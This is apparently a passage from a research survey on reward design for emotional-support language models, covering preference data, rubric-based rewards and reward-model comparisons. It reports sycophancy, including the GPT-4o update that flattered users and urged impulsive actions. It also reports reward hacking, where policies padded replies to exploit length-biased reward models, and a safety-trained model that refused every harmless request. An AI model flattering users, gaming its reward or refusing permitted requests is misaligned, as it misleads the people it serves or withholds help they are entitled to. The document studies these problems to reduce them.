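The model trained on all five surveyed qualities plus safety won 74.1 percent of comparisons for overall preference, while a version trained on general principles of conversation, such as being relevant and clear, won 56.9 percent. But the first model's safety advantage over the untrained model shrank to 52.3 against 46.8 percent, which was not statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues call for safety to be a hard constraint. MODPO doesn't provide one, because it treats safety as one term in a weighted sum, so large gains elsewhere can outweigh it.

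Six licensed clinicians compared this model's replies with the untrained model's on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model on every criterion. A majority preferred it overall on 64 posts, or 70.3 percent of those without a tie. GPT-5's simulated clients had chosen it on all of them, so their choices probably overstate the improvement.

### Whose choices the data contain

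The clinicians in this study hardly agreed about which reply was better overall. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.05 for overall quality and 0.18 for safety, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two therapists in the PsychoCounsel study agreed far more often, but they judged pairs with a large difference in score, and their figure isn't corrected for chance. Asking therapists to choose therefore doesn't guarantee a consistent standard, particularly for replies of similar quality.

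Clients know things that clinicians can't see, such as whether a reply made them feel judged. But they may not notice what a reply left out. A client whose symptoms suggest a serious illness might prefer a warm reply to one that recommends an assessment. The personas also contain only a general description of what a client values, not that client's reactions to particular replies.

Ordinary users supply most of the preferences behind general assistants, and how developers ask for them matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large datasets. A judge model rated how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last column of the table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. It covers only claims about morality or relationships that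 the judge model rated invalid.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Difference for invalid claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they wrote the message | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

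Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often where it was appropriate. But Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured it when a claim about morality or relationships was wrong. A reward model trained on their votes might well favour a reply that tells the person who missed the party that the friend had been pretending all along. The datasets also differ in their messages and in the models that wrote the replies, so it's unclear from the figures how much of the contrast is due to differences between the people who chose the replies.

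### Do preferences teach models to agree?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't, and many researchers trace it to training on people's preferences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided early evidence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from the HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or well written, then tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive, but no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. When the team optimised replies against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

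Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a policy more sycophantic. Let *A* be 1 if a reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the policy that maximises the usual objective, the change in the average of *A* is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

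Agreement therefore increases exactly when the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average e^(r/β) than its correcting replies. When β is large, training changes the policy only a little, and agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

If β is small, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every correcting reply scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the tenth, a charming one, scores 5. Agreement then averages only 0.5, so a developer who compares only average scores would expect training to reduce it. With β at 10, agreement does fall slightly, to 49 percent, but with β at 1 it rises to 85 percent because the policy learns to write the charming reply.

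The formula doesn't show how common such rewards are. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score replies to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Sampling more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

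They also conjecture that rewards encourage more sycophancy when the same person writes a message and rates the replies, because people tend to favour what they already believe. Chatbot Arena's figures fit this idea but don't test it.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenges the usual explanation that preference training causes sycophancy. It measured sycophancy in three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text (pretraining), then to copy example replies (fine-tuning), and were then trained on preferences. After fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of what it was after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. For one model, agreement with users' opinions rose most in a later stage, reinforcement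 learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The benchmark closest to emotional support uses requests for advice and posts about personal conflicts. It gave these scores:

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

This benchmark counts emotional validation as sycophancy, along with indirect advice and acceptance of the user's assumptions. Some of the jump at fine-tuning may therefore come from models learning to acknowledge feelings, which they can do without endorsing anything.

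Preferences may also have influenced training earlier than the table suggests, because much of the fine-tuning data was written by advanced models that had been trained on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues say they can't trace this influence. They also found that, in all three models, preferred replies activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than rejected ones did, so the preference data favoured agreement.

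These results are consistent with the formula, which describes how optimisation changes a given starting model. A model that already agrees almost every time has little room to agree more.

Some of the disagreement also arises because "sycophancy" is used for different behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models with only pretraining leaned towards an answer that the user suggested in the question. Those models much less often dropped a correct answer after the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". That behaviour had emerged by the end of fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in one family of models and increased it in another.

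Replacing people's choices with written criteria doesn't necessarily reduce inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model on rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that played down those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

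### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-known case of a preference signal going wrong, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Unlike preference pairs, these ratings each judge a single reply without comparing it to another. The rater is also the person who wrote the message, which is the situation that worries Shapira and colleagues. Someone who has just sent a friend an angry message may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls the anger justified.

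OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each of the other changes had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, so the episode is weaker evidence against it than people often assume.

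The failure of the pre-release checks is better documented. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check on the new reward because they reflected the same kind of short-term approval that it measured. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when users' ratings are good.

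### Using preference pairs to reduce agreement

Preference learning can also make a model agree less, if the pairs favour replies that don't agree. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained models this way to lead teaching conversations with autistic children. The approach follows applied behaviour analysis, in which the therapist avoids praising a wrong answer, repeats or simplifies the question, and offers a prompt if needed. General-purpose models tend to praise the wrong answer, or to follow along when the child changes the subject.

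The researchers took passages from real therapy conversations and had a language model write a wrong or evasive answer for the child. A model trained on such conversations replied, and GPT-4.1 changed as few words as possible to turn a bad reply into a good one or the reverse. The original and edited replies formed a pair. After a specialist removed unsuitable pairs, 912 remained for training and 182 for testing.

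Suppose a child says that fish live in trees. The rejected reply might be "Great answer! Where do fish live?" and the preferred one "Listen again. Where do fish live?" Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected reply, including the perfectly good question. TD-DPO gives each token of the rejected reply a weight *w_t*:

$$\log\pi_{\text{weighted}}(y_l\mid x)=\sum_t w_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

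Results were best when tokens that differ between the replies, such as "Great answer!", had a weight of 2 and tokens the replies share had a weight of 0.5. A specialist then judged how often each model avoided affirming an error or following a change of subject.

| Training | Llama3-Chinese-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 32.4% | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuning on therapy conversations | 60.4% | 64.8% | 57.1% |
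| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 79.7% | 81.3% | 87.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then TD-DPO | 89.0% | 90.7% | 92.9% |

Ordinary DPO achieved most of the improvement, but it lengthened the Qwen model's average reply on this test from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens and made repeated phrases four times as common. TD-DPO kept replies short and reduced repetition. Three clinicians also rated 50 conversations with a simulated child and judged that, of all the models, the one trained with TD-DPO came closest to real therapists in following the method.

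No children took part in these tests. The task is easier to label than most emotional support, because the therapist's question usually has a right answer and the method prescribes what to do when the child doesn't give it. There is no right answer to the message about the party, so labellers would first have to decide how much agreement is too much.

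## Criteria learned from preferences

A learned reward model captures what people prefer but doesn't show which qualities it rewards. A rubric states those qualities, but its writers have to guess how much each one should count. Several recent methods combine the two by keeping the criteria in words and using data to select or weight them.

### Learning only the weights

The simplest version keeps the criteria fixed and learns only their weights. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, 89 of which mattered for their experiments. Three open models each scored replies on these criteria and ranked the replies according to the constitution. The researchers then calculated the weights that best reproduced each model's ranking from its scores. The preferences came from models, but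 the same calculation would work with people's choices.

For one model, Gemma, the weight for sycophancy was positive, so the reward favoured flattery even though the constitution discourages it. Gaebler and colleagues could see this and change the weight to a penalty. With a larger penalty, the trained models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it. They also tried a rule that prevents such mistakes by never allowing a positive weight for an undesirable behaviour or a negative weight for a desirable one.

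Fixed criteria can also keep some biases out of the reward. When the researchers added gender stereotypes to preferences about job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained model. Rubric-based rewards passed on much less of it, because no criterion measured which gender a recommendation favoured. But the researchers trained their models to copy the best replies from a fixed set. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because the policy can find new ways to score well.

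*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) infers the weights of a rubric's criteria from a rater's choices between replies. Its procedure also detects when no set of weights fits all the choices, a problem more data can't fix. This could easily happen in support conversations. Suppose someone prefers a comforting reply at first and a practical one later. If the two replies get the same scores on each criterion both times, no fixed weights can explain both choices.

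### A new rubric for every turn

CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution), which *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* introduced in September 2026, lets the weights and criteria change during the conversation. People fix only three dimensions:

- Cognitive empathy means understanding the person's situation and helping them make sense of it.
- Affective empathy means recognising and validating their feelings.
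- Proactive empathy means strengthening their ability to move forward.

Before each reply, a language model called the generator reads the conversation and writes a rubric with three dimensions. It gives each dimension a weight and a few criteria, and the weights add up to 1. Each criterion describes the kind of reply that gets each score from 0 to 5.

The generator first learns to copy 1,500 example rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote these for existing support conversations, using the supporter's actual reply and labels for the strategies in it. Two other models then checked that the criteria were clear, suited to the turn and not repetitive.

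The second stage uses 2,800 preference pairs. The researchers took conversations between people and dialogue models, stopped them partway, and had three strong models write the next reply. Three annotators, who had not taken part in the conversations, compared each pair, and the majority decided which reply was better. GRPO then trains the generator on this reward:

$$r_{\text{gen}}=r_{\text{pref}}+0.1\,r_{\text{align}}+0.3\,r_{\text{format}}$$

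$$r_{\text{pref}}=\sum_{d} \frac{w_d}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\tanh\left(\frac{s^{+}_{d,i}-s^{-}_{d,i}}{0.7}\right)$$

Here *w_d* is the weight of dimension *d* and *n_d* is its number of criteria. On each criterion, a judge model scores the preferred reply *s⁺* and the rejected reply *s⁻*. The reward is therefore higher when the reply that people chose scores better on the rubric. The tanh function keeps each criterion's contribution between −1 and 1. If the scores run from 0 to 5, a lead of one point already contributes 0.89, so which reply wins on a criterion matters much more than the margin.

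The generator receives the conversation but not the two replies, so it has to predict what people will value and can't tailor its criteria to the reply they preferred. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had earlier trained a generator in a similar way, on people's preferences between research reports.

The alignment reward, r_align, measures how well the weights match the strategies in the preferred reply. Each strategy is assigned to a dimension; for example, questioning counts as cognitive, validation as affective and advice as proactive. The reward starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 if the most frequent dimension doesn't have the highest weight, and by another 0.5 if an absent dimension has a higher weight than one that is present. The format reward is 1 if the rubric has the required structure and 0 otherwise.

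The generator then stays frozen while the policy trains. The judge scores each of the policy's replies on the new rubric, with scores scaled to between 0 and 1, and the policy's reward is:

$$r_{\text{policy}}=\sum_{d} \frac{w_d}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}s_{d,i}$$

All replies in a GRPO group share the same rubric, so the policy can't gain by attracting an easier one.

### How the weights change the better reply

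Suppose the policy generates two possible replies to the person who missed the party. The first offers comfort, "Finding out from photos must have hurt. It makes sense that it still stings." The second offers help with planning, "What would you most like your friend to understand? We could work out how to start that conversation." The scores and weights in the table are invented, and the weights are listed in the order cognitive, affective, proactive.

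| Reply | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Early turn (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Late turn (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.68** | 0.40 |
| Helps plan | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.54 | **0.74** |

The comforting reply scores higher at the early turn, with 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the planning reply scores higher at the late turn. With equal weights, the planning reply would score higher at both turns, 0.63 to 0.53, and the policy would learn to start planning with someone who saw the photos an hour ago.

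In practice, CARE's criteria change along with the weights, so the scores would change too. Its weights also seem less extreme than these. In three published cases, the highest was between 0.40 and 0.45. On average, affective empathy had the highest weight early in the conversation, and cognitive empathy overtook it around the eighth turn. Proactive empathy remained less important.

### Results and ablations

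The researchers replaced the rewards in RLVER and MICA with CARE's and trained Qwen2.5-7B with each modified method. They tested the resulting models on the same three benchmarks, with the same three judges, as the original RLVER and MICA models.

| Benchmark | Judge | CARE in MICA | CARE in RLVER | Lead of CARE in RLVER over original MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.4 | 91.4 | 12.4 |
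| SentientBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.9 | 15.3 |
| SentientBench | GPT-5.5 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 14.0 |
| EQBench3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.5 | 55.9 | 4.4 |
| EQBench3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8 | 59.6 | 7.7 |
| EQBench3 | GPT-5.5 | 37.6 | 37.7 | 2.6 |
| EMPA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.8 | 95.8 | 43.7 |
| EMPA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.2 | 83.5 | 55.4 |
| EMPA | GPT-5.5 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 13.0 |

CARE came out ahead with every judge, but its lead varies widely with the benchmark and the judge. The largest gains are on EMPA, which measures the same three dimensions of empathy that CARE rewards. The gains are much smaller on EQBench3, where all three judges also rated CARE's models as less warm than MICA's. GPT-5.5 rated warmth at 7.8 for CARE in RLVER, 10.6 for MICA and 9.7 for the untrained model.

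Models that scored higher before training gained less from CARE. It raised Qwen3-8B's EQBench3 score from 61.6 to 68.2 and Qwen3-32B's from 73.5 to 76.4.

Language models wrote and filtered the example rubrics, scored the replies in training and judged them on the benchmarks. The main independent evidence is the human comparison with RLVER and MICA, in which people chose CARE's replies about half the time.

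Changing one part of the reward at a time produced large differences on SentientBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| MICA's reward model | 22.9 |
| Generator trained only on the example rubrics | 28.2 |
| CARE's weights with six fixed criteria | 41.6 |
| CARE's criteria with equal weights | 64.2 |
| Complete CARE | 91.4 |

The changing criteria contributed more than the changing weights. None of these versions kept both fixed, so the table doesn't compare CARE directly with an ordinary rubric.

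Training the generator on people's preferences raised the policy's score from 28.2 to 91.4 but improved the generator's predictions of those preferences much less. On 166 new pairs of replies, its rubrics scored the preferred reply higher in 47.6 percent of pairs before this training and 59.4 percent after it. After training, they scored the rejected reply higher in 29.1 percent of pairs, and the rest were ties.

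The policy may have gained so much partly because preference training moved weight towards affective empathy in early turns. Its training conversations lasted eight turns, so affective empathy probably had the highest weight for most of each conversation. SentientBench's simulated clients may respond especially well to affective empathy.

### Who checks the criteria

One of the published example rubrics covers a conversation with a manager whose team member refuses to adopt a shared process. It gives 3 points out of 5 to a reply that "explicitly affirms the seeker's commendable action" of considering the team member's needs, and 4 to one that calls this a leadership strength. The criterion rewards endorsing the manager's conduct as well as validation. Readers can see this in the rubric, but the same tendency would be hard to find in a learned reward model.

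Someone still has to read the generated rubrics. The filtering models checked whether the criteria were clear and specific, but no clinician approved each one. Reading them all during training would be impractical. If each training step covers eight conversations of eight turns, 100 steps produce about 6,400 rubrics with nearly 50,000 criteria. A developer also can't fix a recurring problem by rewriting one line, because the generator writes new criteria at every turn. The developer would have to change the training data or add a rule that overrides the generator.

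Biases in the preferences can also affect the criteria and their weights. If annotators favour comforting replies even when a question would help more, the rubric generator can learn to give affective empathy too much weight. Each rubric might still look reasonable, and the bias would show only in the average over many conversations.

Length is another possible bias. The preferred replies in CARE's data averaged 76 words and the rejected ones 70. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training on preferences can greatly amplify a slight preference for length. In a rubric, this bias could appear as extra criteria that each require something more.

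A generator that predicts preferences well may still write poor criteria. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that telling two replies apart is a different goal from being faithful to the task. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a generated rubric scored an answer that stated a definite probability without support 64 points higher than an honest one.

### Revising rubrics during training

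CARE's generator stays the same while the policy changes. Other methods keep revising the rubric, though most were developed for general questions rather than emotional support. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts from rubrics written by people. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of replies, each with one reply from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria, and a second step removes duplicates.

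The argument for adding criteria assumes that a reply's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria. The error in each training update then has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a correct criterion lowers that limit. The argument doesn't guarantee this for a mistaken criterion, and the method relies on a language model to choose which differences to reward.

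The method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, from 46.4 percent with the original rubrics to 55.0 percent. After correction for reply length, the win rate rose only from 28.0 to 30.4 percent, so longer replies probably explain much of the improvement.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) addresses the problem that, as a policy improves, all its replies may meet the obvious criteria, which then no longer help to rank them. DynamicRubric shows the criteria generator the replies it has to compare and rewards it for criteria that only some of them meet. If a share *p* of the replies meets a criterion, the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of them meet it and 0 when all do.

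A pointless criterion, such as whether a reply begins with "I", could also split the replies in half. DynamicRubric therefore also rewards the generator for putting a separate set of replies in their known order of quality. In a second round of training, the policy improved more with a generator retrained on the policy's current replies than with the old generator. CARE's frozen generator might likewise become less useful if training ran much longer.

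Other methods differ in what they update and when. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the generator and the policy against each other at every step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) chooses which of the two to train based on how informative the rewards are. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) also trains the judge, alternating between it and the generator.

### Readable penalties for a learned reward

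Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, applied the idea to counselling. They kept a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences and subtracted penalties written during training:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

Here *h_j* is 1 if a judge model finds that the reply shows bad habit *j*, and 0 otherwise. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 replies with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward and can add one penalty to the list. A penalty is dropped when no reply in a step triggers it.

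The method, called Dynalize, produced 20 penalties in 200 steps. They covered habits such as asking several questions at once, restating the client's words at length, and telling the client what they have realised before they say so.

The researchers tested the policy on MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6. With the reward model alone, the score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 by the end of training, while the reward kept rising. With the penalties added, the score ended at 3.84. The model that wrote the penalties also judged this test, but two other judges found a similar advantage.

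Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs that illustrated the bad habits. The policy then exploited it in mostly different ways, so correcting the reward model's known faults was not enough to prevent exploitation.

Some of the penalties are debatable as counselling standards. One applies when the counsellor introduces an observation with a phrase like "tell me if this misses the mark", although this invites the client to correct a mistaken interpretation. Another discourages offering the client a choice between two directions, although doing so could support the client's autonomy. The psychologists whose preferences trained the reward model might have valued both practices, but the method lets a language model penalise these practices without consulting the psychologists.

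## Written criteria and learned reward models compared

Few experiments compare written criteria directly with a learned reward model, and most of those also change something else, often the form of the scorer. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, while a judge model can reason in words before giving its verdict. Developers can train a judge model on preference pairs too, so if a judge outperforms a scalar model, the written criteria aren't necessarily the reason.

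### Recognising the counsellor's reply

Zhou and colleagues used PRMB, their CBT benchmark, to test how well nine scalar reward models and seven judge models recognise good counselling. The benchmark covers 118 cases of six sessions each. For each prompt, a model received summaries of the earlier sessions and the current one, followed by the latest turns. It had to pick the original counsellor's reply from a pair or a group of five.

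Ten language models wrote the worse replies, which were modelled on therapy clients' bad experiences. Zhou and colleagues wanted flaws that only an expert would notice, since small harms can add up over a course of therapy. They removed replies that were much longer or shorter than the counsellor's, so that length wouldn't reveal which reply was worse.

Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the pairs. All three chose the same reply in 84 percent of them, and their majority vote matched the intended answer in 96 percent. The check did not include groups of five.

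| Model | Type | Better of two | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | | 50% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 86% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 84% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Judge | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Judge | 84% | 63% |

The best scalar model scored highest on pairs, but DeepSeek scored highest on groups of five. Scores generally dropped from pairs to groups. Much of this drop is expected, because picking the best of five replies means winning four comparisons, and a model that is right on 86 percent of pairs would win four independent comparisons only about 55 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues, however, interpret the drop as a sign that pairwise tests overestimate reward models. DeepSeek did almost as well on groups as on pairs, possibly because a judge model can compare all five replies at once, while a scalar model scores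 each one separately.

The judge models picked a reply directly instead of scoring it item by item on a therapy scale, so PRMB compares two kinds of scorer more than it compares written with learned standards. A follow-up test comes closer to comparing the standards. When Zhou and colleagues gave three of the judge models relevant reference material on CBT, all three became more accurate, and the smallest improved from 40 to 48 percent on groups of five. Asking the same models to reason step by step made all three less accurate on groups, and the smallest fell to 25 percent.

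Scorers also detected some flaws more reliably than others. Six of the leading models averaged 86 percent on pairs in which the therapist misbehaved, for example by judging the client, but 79 percent when the flaw concerned the effects of treatment, such as a loss of hope. A policy trained on such a reward would get a weaker signal about these effects.

The sources of the benchmark's replies complicate the comparison. Language models wrote every bad reply, while many of the good ones came from textbooks and recorded cases, so a scorer could get some answers right by recognising the difference in style. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which were also tested as scorers, wrote some of the bad replies, so any bias towards their own style would have lowered their scores.

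Zhou and colleagues tested the reward models by having them choose among replies, without training a policy on any of these rewards. Four small models wrote 16 replies to each new prompt, and each reward model chose the best. The researchers measured how similar the chosen reply was to the original counsellor's with BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word. Reward models that ranked higher on PRMB tended to choose more similar replies, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The correlation for RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, was 0.63, so the result is only weak evidence that a CBT benchmark predicts this similarity better than a general one.

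It is also a weak test of counselling quality, as Zhou and colleagues partly acknowledge. A good reply that takes a different approach from the counsellor's gets a low BERTScore. Both the benchmark and the follow-up measure use the original reply as the right answer, so some correlation between them is likely from the start.

### A more accurate reward model that failed in training

A reward model that ranks existing replies well can still fail once a policy optimises against it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, encountered this problem while developing a companion chatbot at NatureSelect. They trained a 72-billion-parameter scalar model and a 32-billion-parameter judge model on the same preference data. The judge infers from the conversation what the user needs, then decides which of two replies better meets that need. Both rewards were learned, so the experiment compares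 a single numerical score with written reasoning.

The preference data also drew on written principles. For each conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the user's needs, wrote five replies graded from 1 to 5 according to general principles of empathy, and rewrote the weaker ones. The best version and a lower-scoring reply then formed a pair. The people who had written the conversations checked the analyses and grades, because the team thought annotators rating replies meant for someone else would tend to judge by their own preferences.

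| Reward model | New pairs from the same source | Pairs with replies from a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 72 billion parameters | 98% | 78% |
| Trained judge, 32 billion parameters | 93% | 69% |
| Trained judge, 8 billion parameters | 83% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a long prompt | 89% | 92% |

The judges faced a harder test than the scalar model. A judge was marked correct only if it chose the right reply when the pair was shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The scalar model scores each reply separately, so order does not affect its scores.

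In training, however, the policy quickly exploited the scalar model. Within a few steps, its replies grew to the maximum length, and the reward rose with them. The preferred replies in the training data were usually longer, and a manual audit confirmed that longer replies were often better. But the scalar model had learned to reward length regardless of content. The test pairs came from the same source and probably had the same pattern, so rewarding length probably helped the model reach 98 percent.

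With the judge model, the reward rose steadily and replies did not suddenly lengthen. But the judge also used a different kind of reward, comparing each reply with a reference reply and giving 1 point if the policy's reply was better and 0 if not. To find out how much the reference comparison and the binary score mattered, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried each with the scalar model.

For a scalar model *r*, comparing a reply *y* with a reference *y*_ref amounts to using the Bradley–Terry formula as the reward:

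$$r'(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

This delayed the exploitation from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Turning the probability into a yes-or-no reward also delayed it. An example with invented scores shows why both changes help. Suppose the reference has a raw score of 1.

| Policy's reply | Raw score | Probability of beating the reference | Yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
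| Slightly worse than the reference | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Slightly better | 1.5 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Slightly better, with padding | 3 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Slightly better, with more padding | 5 | 0.98 | 1 |

The extra padding in the last reply adds 2 points to the raw score, 0.10 to the probability and nothing to the yes-or-no reward. But a padded reply never scores lower than the same reply without padding. If the scalar model gives longer replies higher scores, padding can still lift a poor reply above the reference. These changes reduce the benefit of the exploit without removing its cause, which may be why they only delayed it.

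A yes-or-no reward also needs a reference reply that is suitably hard to beat, because the policy learns nothing from a group of replies that all beat the reference. Echo-N1 therefore used references that Gemini had rated 3 out of 5, and it discarded messages on which the policy already reliably did well.

The judge could also learn bad habits, because the team trained it by reinforcement learning too. With only two replies to choose from, a guess is right half the time, so a reward for the verdict alone would often reward poor reasoning. Zhang, Sun and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a process score between 0 and 1:

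$$R_{\text{judge}}=R_{\text{process}}\times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

The process score depends on how many of the key reasoning steps the judge's response covers and whether it follows the required format. A correct verdict with a process score of 0.5 earns 0.5, while a wrong verdict earns 0 however good the reasoning. If the formula averaged the two parts, a wrong verdict with perfect reasoning would still earn 0.5. In training without the process score, the reward soon levelled off and accuracy on held-out examples declined, whereas accuracy kept improving when the score was included.

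Accuracy was also a poor guide to choosing the judge for a second reward in the same project, which scored how human a reply sounded. One version of the judge read only the reply and correctly classified 91 percent of a set of deliberately difficult examples. Another also read the conversation and classified only 31 percent correctly. But the policy trained with the first version learned to write natural-sounding sentences that didn't follow logically from the conversation, so the team used the second.

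The evidence for the reasoning judge comes mainly from training curves. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while its starting model failed in all 30, but the team didn't report a comparable result for a policy trained on the scalar model. They also didn't have people compare the two policies' replies. The experiment is evidence that the judge provides a more stable reward, but weaker evidence of how much it improved the support the model gave.

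### Rules against human ratings

OpenAI made an earlier comparison that comes closer to testing written against learned standards. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model that had learned what people find helpful. They added points for simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user":

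$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{RM}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here *φ_i* is the probability that statement *i* is true, according to a judge model. The researchers fitted the weights *w_i* to synthetic replies that they had ranked by OpenAI's written rules. They labelled only 518 replies by hand, to improve the judge's instructions. For comparison, they trained another model with a reward model that had also learned from annotators' safety ratings. Members of the team then evaluated the models' replies without knowing which model each came from.

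| Reward | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules gave the highest F1, the harmonic mean of the first two columns. But F1 weights needless refusals and unsafe replies equally. A developer who considers unsafe replies much worse could reasonably prefer the model trained on human ratings, which produced none.

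The human ratings reflected unintended standards. In one experiment on self-harm, some annotators preferred replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people elsewhere. The first model trained on the ratings refused every harmless request in the test because the data contained too few low-rated examples of needless refusals. The researchers had to add such examples and retrain the reward model. A written rule can penalise each needless refusal as soon as the policy produces it.

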